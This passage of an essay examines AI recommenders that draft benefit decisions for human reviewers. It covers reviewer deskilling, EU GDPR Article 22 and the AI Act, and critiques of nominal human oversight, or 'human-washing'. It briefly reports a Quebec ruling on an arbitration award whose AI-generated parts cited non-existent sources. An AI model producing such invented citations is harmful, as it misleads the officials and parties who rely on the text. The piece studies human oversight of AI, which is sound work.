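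The increase in cases should be treated with some caution. If a fifth of the judges were responsible for all of it, each of them must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases, which seems a lot for a tool they opened once or twice a week. The court records also end in 2024, before the group given access to the tool but only general training had started, so the study cannot show whether the tool would have had the same effect without the special training.

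Mehmood and colleagues' trial with judges in Pakistan shows that a fairly short course can change what officials use AI for, and an authority could reasonably expect the same of reviewers. But each judge worked alone with an assistant, without a rival draft. The researchers also did not measure how often judges caught the assistant's mistakes, so the trial does not show whether a course can teach reviewers to choose the better of two drafts. To find out, the authority would have to test reviewers on checked disputes before and after training.

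### Where the next reviewers will come from

Today's reviewers learned the work by drafting decisions. If recommenders take over most of the drafting, junior staff may never get enough practice to replace these reviewers. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma of oversight, because using AI can weaken the expertise needed to oversee it.

Writers on public administration have raised the same worry but not measured the loss. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, suggests that automating tasks once done by experienced staff may remove chances to build tacit knowledge. It adds that managers may start judging staff by how much they process. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could gradually lose skills when they work with a capable AI assistant, but bases this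 warning on research into other kinds of work.

The most discussed measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced an AI aid to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

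The fall may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths doctors find. The number of growths found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The study is an early but fairly weak warning that even experts may get worse.

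How beginners use the AI matters a great deal. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those who had AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, especially if they used the help passively. Finding faults in code is fairly close to what a reviewer does with a draft.

Other experiments suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. This may be because weaker solvers asked more often, but skill was more closely linked to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) even found that students who had AI while studying a new topic scored higher on later tests without it. The gain lasted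 for those who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write their essay.

This evidence supports the obvious reply to the worry about future reviewers, which is that both designs keep people drafting. How much they draft depends on the arrangement. Imagine an office with ten caseworkers and 1,000 cases a year, and suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody needs to have written 500 drafts before becoming a reviewer:

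| Arrangement | Drafts by caseworkers per year | Years to reach 500 each |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 1,000 | 5 |
| Administrative Turing test in every case | 1,000 | 5 |
| Split caseload, half to caseworkers | 500 | 10 |
| Split caseload, a fifth to caseworkers | 200 | 25 |
| Administrative Turing test in 10 per cent of cases, recommender drafts the rest alone | 100 | 50 |

Caseworkers get practice even from drafts that the reviewer rejects, so the administrative Turing test is much better for training people than for supplying the recommender with human texts. But the reply works only if the office runs the test in most cases. Under the 80/20 split, the office could keep just two caseworkers, who would each write 100 drafts a year and be ready for the reviewer's job after five years. The office would then have two candidates instead of ten.

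Caseworkers also have to do the thinking themselves. If a chatbot writes their draft, they lose the practice and the reviewer loses an independent opinion. In Colorado, the tool closed the gap between two weaker caseworkers and their colleagues, but the trial did not test whether they kept the improvement without it. A caseworker could finish a draft alone and then see the recommender's version, the reviewer's choice and the reasons for that choice. This would use the AI more like a tutor and give junior staff feedback that caseworkers rarely get now.

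Beginners also need easy cases to learn from, and they would lose these if an office gave them all to the recommender. Random assignment, as in the split caseload, gives beginners a mixture of easy and hard cases.

Neither design keeps the reviewers themselves in practice. A head of office who spends ten years choosing between drafts may slowly lose the ability to write one, and if the Polish finding is right, long experience offers limited protection against this. The random sample of manual cases that Engstrom and Ho propose could help if reviewers decided some of those cases without seeing a draft.

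## Whether the law treats the reviewer's choice as a human decision

An authority that uses arbitration also needs the reviewer for a legal reason, because EU law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Olsen and colleagues expect both of their designs to avoid that restriction because a senior official finalises every letter. But the legal position may change if the official finalises a letter without reading it.

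### When a human signature is not enough

The restriction comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing the parent's benefit has legal effects, so the difficult question is whether the refusal was based "solely" on automated processing.

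Article 22 allows automated decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the person explicitly agrees to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A municipality could realistically use only the last of these. The parent's case faces a further restriction because it depends on the child's medical records. An automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again only with safeguards. The regulation's preamble, which is not binding in itself, adds that automated decisions should not concern a child. The applicant is an adult, but the decision does evaluate a child's health. If the reviewer's signature does not make the decision a human one, the municipality will struggle to find another legal basis for it.

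The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

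The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know the logic. The EU court closed the gap by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and not just a right that people have to invoke.

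A benefits office differs from the lender in two ways. The municipality both runs the recommender and signs the decision, so no second organisation can use the split between those roles to avoid responsibility. And in arbitration, a caseworker has separately decided the same case. But the court worried that companies could circumvent Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step, and a municipality could do the same with a machine's draft. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a rubber-stamp approval does not take a decision out of Article 22, as Burns Media's *GDPR Article 22 automated decision making* explains. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

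### Three reviewers and the same two drafts

In the first hypothetical office, the recommender and the caseworker disagree in 160 of 1,000 cases. One reviewer reads both drafts and has a selection accuracy of 75 per cent. Another signs whichever draft comes first, and the order is random. A third picks the recommender's draft in 95 per cent of disputes, whether or not it is right.

| Reviewer | Final outcomes that match the recommender's, per 1,000 | Disputes in which the machine's draft wins | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
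|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both drafts | 930 | 90 of 160 | 900 |
| Signs the first letter | 920 | 80 of 160 | 860 |
| Nearly always picks the machine's | 992 | 152 of 160 | 878 |

A court that looked only at how often the outcome matched the recommender's would find a rate above 90 per cent for all three officials, and a slightly higher rate for the careful reader than for the one who reads nothing. The rate is high because the two drafters usually agree. A lender that follows a credit score has no second opinion, so a high rate there is better evidence of reliance. In arbitration, the cases where the drafters disagree are more informative than the overall rate.

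The reviewer who reads both drafts almost certainly makes a human decision, at least if they can also consult the file and reject either draft. The machine's draft may well persuade them, but Article 22 does not forbid that.

A reviewer who signs whichever letter is on top makes no real decision about the parent. If the caseworker wrote that letter, a person has still decided the case, but if the machine wrote it, the software has determined the result. The municipality could not defend the machine's letters by arguing that the caseworker had usually reached the same outcome, because in 80 disputes the machine's letter went out although the caseworker had reached the opposite result and nobody had considered why. The right in Article 22 belongs to each person, so letters written by caseworkers in other cases would not help these parents.

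The reviewer who nearly always picks the machine's draft is the hardest to classify. If they do it from habit, their conduct resembles the lender's, but careful reading could produce the same pattern of choices. The better hypothetical recommender is right in 60 of 70 disputes, so even a perfect reviewer would choose its draft 86 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is not told who wrote each draft cannot knowingly defer to the machine. There is no known ruling on such a case, and the wording of the SCHUFA decision could support either answer, because the court stressed how strongly the score affected the result.

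An authority would therefore need evidence of what its reviewers actually do, such as which documents they opened and why they rejected the other draft. Regulators look for such evidence. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement and applied Article 22 to the credit agency that had supplied the score.

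The legally safest reviewer is not always the most accurate. In the office with the better recommender, the careful reader makes slightly more mistakes than an official who signs every machine draft. Article 22 would probably forbid signing them all unless a special law allowed it, but the article has a purpose besides accuracy. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects it with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

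As of early December 2026, the wording of Article 22 that the EU adopted in 2016 still applies, but it could change. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package. An early compromise among the member states dropped the rewrite, and EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed its removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

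### What the AI Act requires of the reviewer

A decision that falls outside Article 22 may still be covered by the EU's AI Act of 2024, which also applies to software that only assists an official. The Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It exempts some tools that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a preparatory task. Software that only retrieves precedents might qualify. But the exemption never covers software that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate their health. A recommender that assesses how seriously ill a child is would therefore probably not be exempt.

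Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, shows the current rules. A public body must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The system's provider must design it so that these people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that recommend decisions to humans.

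These requirements resemble the conditions for a good reviewer but are weaker. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still be swayed by it, and neither of the two articles on oversight sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The official who signs first letters could have a law degree, a training certificate and full authority to reject either draft.

Author-blind review does not fit these rules well. A reviewer who does not know which draft the machine wrote can reject that draft but cannot knowingly override the machine or learn where it tends to fail. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an authority could argue that blindness itself protects against automation bias. Revealing the author after the reviewer has recorded a choice would be safer.

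None of the oversight duties applies yet. A regulation that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before that. A municipality that introduced a recommender in early 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before the duties applied. It is uncertain whether regular retraining counts as a significant change.

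The duty to promote AI literacy among staff has applied since February 2025. The July regulation softened it, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A rule about who decides

In American benefits law, merit-staffing rules require state civil servants hired on merit to make benefits decisions, with the aim of keeping politics out of them. The rules are older than modern AI, and Ho and colleagues show that they now conflict with other federal requirements, under which states are supposed to outsource technology. When a contractor's software makes part of the decision, it is unclear which requirement takes precedence. States with large backlogs may have to choose between missing their deadlines and breaking the staffing rules.

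All three reviewers in the table could be merit staff, so a rule about who holds the job does little to distinguish the careful reader from the other two. Ho and colleagues would add a duty to evaluate. They argue that an agency cannot give people due process without measuring whether officials or software are more likely to wrongly deprive them of benefits. An agency that evaluated arbitration this way would see the difference between 900 correct decisions and 860, which it could not learn from a reviewer's job title or signature.

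Britain has moved closer to judging what the official does. Under its version of the data protection rules, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* sets out that anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The official who signs the first letter would probably fail the test, but the reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine is still as hard to classify as before.

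### Whose reasons the letter gives

Olsen and colleagues argue that when a reviewer signs a refusal drafted by the recommender, the law requires only that the letter give adequate legal reasons. A causal explanation of what happened in a caseworker's brain could be accurate and still useless to the parent, because it would not connect the facts of the case to the rule. They think the same is true of the mathematics inside a recommender. The parent needs a legal explanation, which an appeals body can check.

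They compared the duty to give reasons in Denmark, Germany, France, the UK and EU law, and found that none requires full transparency about how the decision-maker works. They also see an advantage in keeping the human standard, because the authority remains fully responsible for its letter however it was produced, and people can question the letter in ordinary language.

The argument works well for the appeal, but it addresses less fully another Danish requirement that Olsen and colleagues report. Reasons must be truthful, meaning that they must correctly state the grounds that support the decision. An appeals body can judge from the letter and the file whether the reasons are legally adequate, but it also needs to know something about the official to judge whether the reasons are the real ones.

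A reviewer who checks the refusal against the file and accepts its argument can truthfully sign it, even though somebody else wrote it, as heads of office have always done. The official who signs the first letter cannot do so truthfully, even if every statement about the child is correct, because the letter gives the child's fairly normal daily life as the ground for refusal when the municipality refused because that letter was on top. The duty of truthfulness therefore requires that the stated reasons played some part in the outcome, although the municipality does not have to explain neurons or code.

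Officials who write their own letters can fail this test too, by deciding on instinct and finding reasons later. Olsen and colleagues suggest that comparing the two drafts may help with this. But a reviewer choosing between drafts might pick the refusal as the better of two poor letters, or agree with its outcome for a reason it does not mention, such as that the parent would not have been at work during those hours. If the reviewer signs it unchanged, the parent may use the appeal to contest a point that did not decide the case. The reviewer should therefore have to correct the reasons even when the outcome is right.

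Other scholars are less sure that the existing duty to give reasons is enough. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of EU bodies that use AI to inform decisions, concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that data protection law and the AI Act, then a draft, did not fill the gaps.

EU law does sometimes require an explanation of how an automated decision was made. The Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case later ruled that organisations must clearly explain the procedures and principles behind such a decision, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. This duty comes from data protection law, so it does not contradict what Olsen and colleagues say about administrative law. But it makes the classification of the reviewer's choice matter to the parent, who can demand an explanation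 of how the recommender works if the refusal counts as automated but may get only the letter if it counts as human.

### A decision that the decision-maker did not make

Frank Pasquale, a law professor writing for AUSPUBLAW, argues that in many cases a human should also formulate the reasons. He rejects the comparison between AI and a law clerk who drafts for a judge, partly because generative AI only predicts the next word. The point about prediction is the weaker part of his case, because GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time in Posner and Saran's experiment, and a letter's legal merits do not depend on how its author produced it.

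His stronger argument is about the person who signs. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred, a minister had relied on a summary of people's submissions. The judges held that he had to consider the submissions himself. He could have help finding out what they contained, but could not adopt someone else's view of their worth. By that standard, a reviewer who carefully compares two polished letters but never opens the medical statements may not have considered the parent's case. The Australian duty came from a particular statute and does not bind a Danish municipality, but the case shows why access to the file matters legally as well as practically.

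In 2026, Quebec's Superior Court applied a similar principle to AI when it quashed a private arbitrator's award because AI had generated significant parts of it. The parties had appointed him, not ChatGPT, to settle their dispute and were entitled to his decision. None of the articles and rulings he relied on in the award exist. The case involved ordinary arbitration rather than a choice between two drafts.

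The court did not forbid help. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, an analysis of the ruling on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, explains that clerks and colleagues may assist with drafting as long as the appointed person actually decides. An award might also survive if the AI's errors were peripheral. The post is generally optimistic about generative AI and suggests it could help officials give clearer and better-justified reasons than they would write alone.

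The ruling gives some support to arbitration between drafts, in which a reviewer reads both and chooses one, because signing a machine's text does not in itself invalidate a decision. But the invented sources made the court suspicious. When a decision contains such signs, a judge may set aside the usual secrecy of deliberations and demand the prompts that the decision-maker gave the AI. As models improve, fewer letters will contain such obvious mistakes, and an official who signs without reading will be harder to catch. The blog proposes that tribunals use internal systems that mark AI-generated text. An authority could hide this mark from an author-blind reviewer but keep it on record for an appeal.

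### Oversight as a cover for poor software

These tests all assume that a conscientious official makes an algorithm safer to use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) disputes this. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide. The policies may then make matters worse, because an agency can introduce a flawed tool and reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the human.

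The first hypothetical office shows how unfair that blame could be. The careful reviewer's name is on all 100 wrong decisions, including 60 in which both drafts were wrong and the reviewer had no correct one to choose.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively is too sweeping for the current evidence. Law students caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes when it quoted its sources, and Colorado's child-protection teams seem to have protected children better with a risk score. A reviewer in arbitration also sees a competing answer, which most overseers in earlier studies did not. But no trial has shown that this is enough for effective oversight, so Green's doubt still applies to the full design.

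The law also offers some protection against shifting blame. SCHUFA tried to make its clients responsible for the decisions, but the court rejected this. The AI Act sets requirements for a system's data and accuracy, and treats human oversight as a safeguard particularly against risks that remain after those requirements are applied. A municipality therefore could not meet the Act's standards just by appointing a good reviewer, though the late start dates limit this protection for now.

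Another reply is that some rubber-stamping is reasonable. AUSPUBLAW quotes the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that it can produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost. That might be true in an office whose recommender is right 96 per cent of the time. But the authority should then seek a law that permits automated decisions with proper safeguards, instead of paying an official to approve them so that they appear to be human decisions.

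Green would still let agencies use an algorithm with human oversight, but they would first have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the oversight works, and get public approval. His proposal resembles the duty to evaluate that Ho and colleagues advocate. For arbitration, the evidence would have to include the reviewer's selection accuracy on disputes that someone has checked.

### Why looking fair is easy

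Public approval might be easy to get for the wrong reasons. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and private arbitration. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision.

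Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. The difference disappeared completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. This supports Green's worry that oversight reassures people whether or not it works.

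The experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed, not how often it reached the right result, and nobody in them chose between two drafts. Feeling fairly treated has some value of its own, because it may make people readier to accept a refusal. But if applicants respond as the participants did, the parent of the sick child would probably find all three reviewers in the table about equally fair. Yet the reviewer who signs the first letter makes 40 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the one who reads both.
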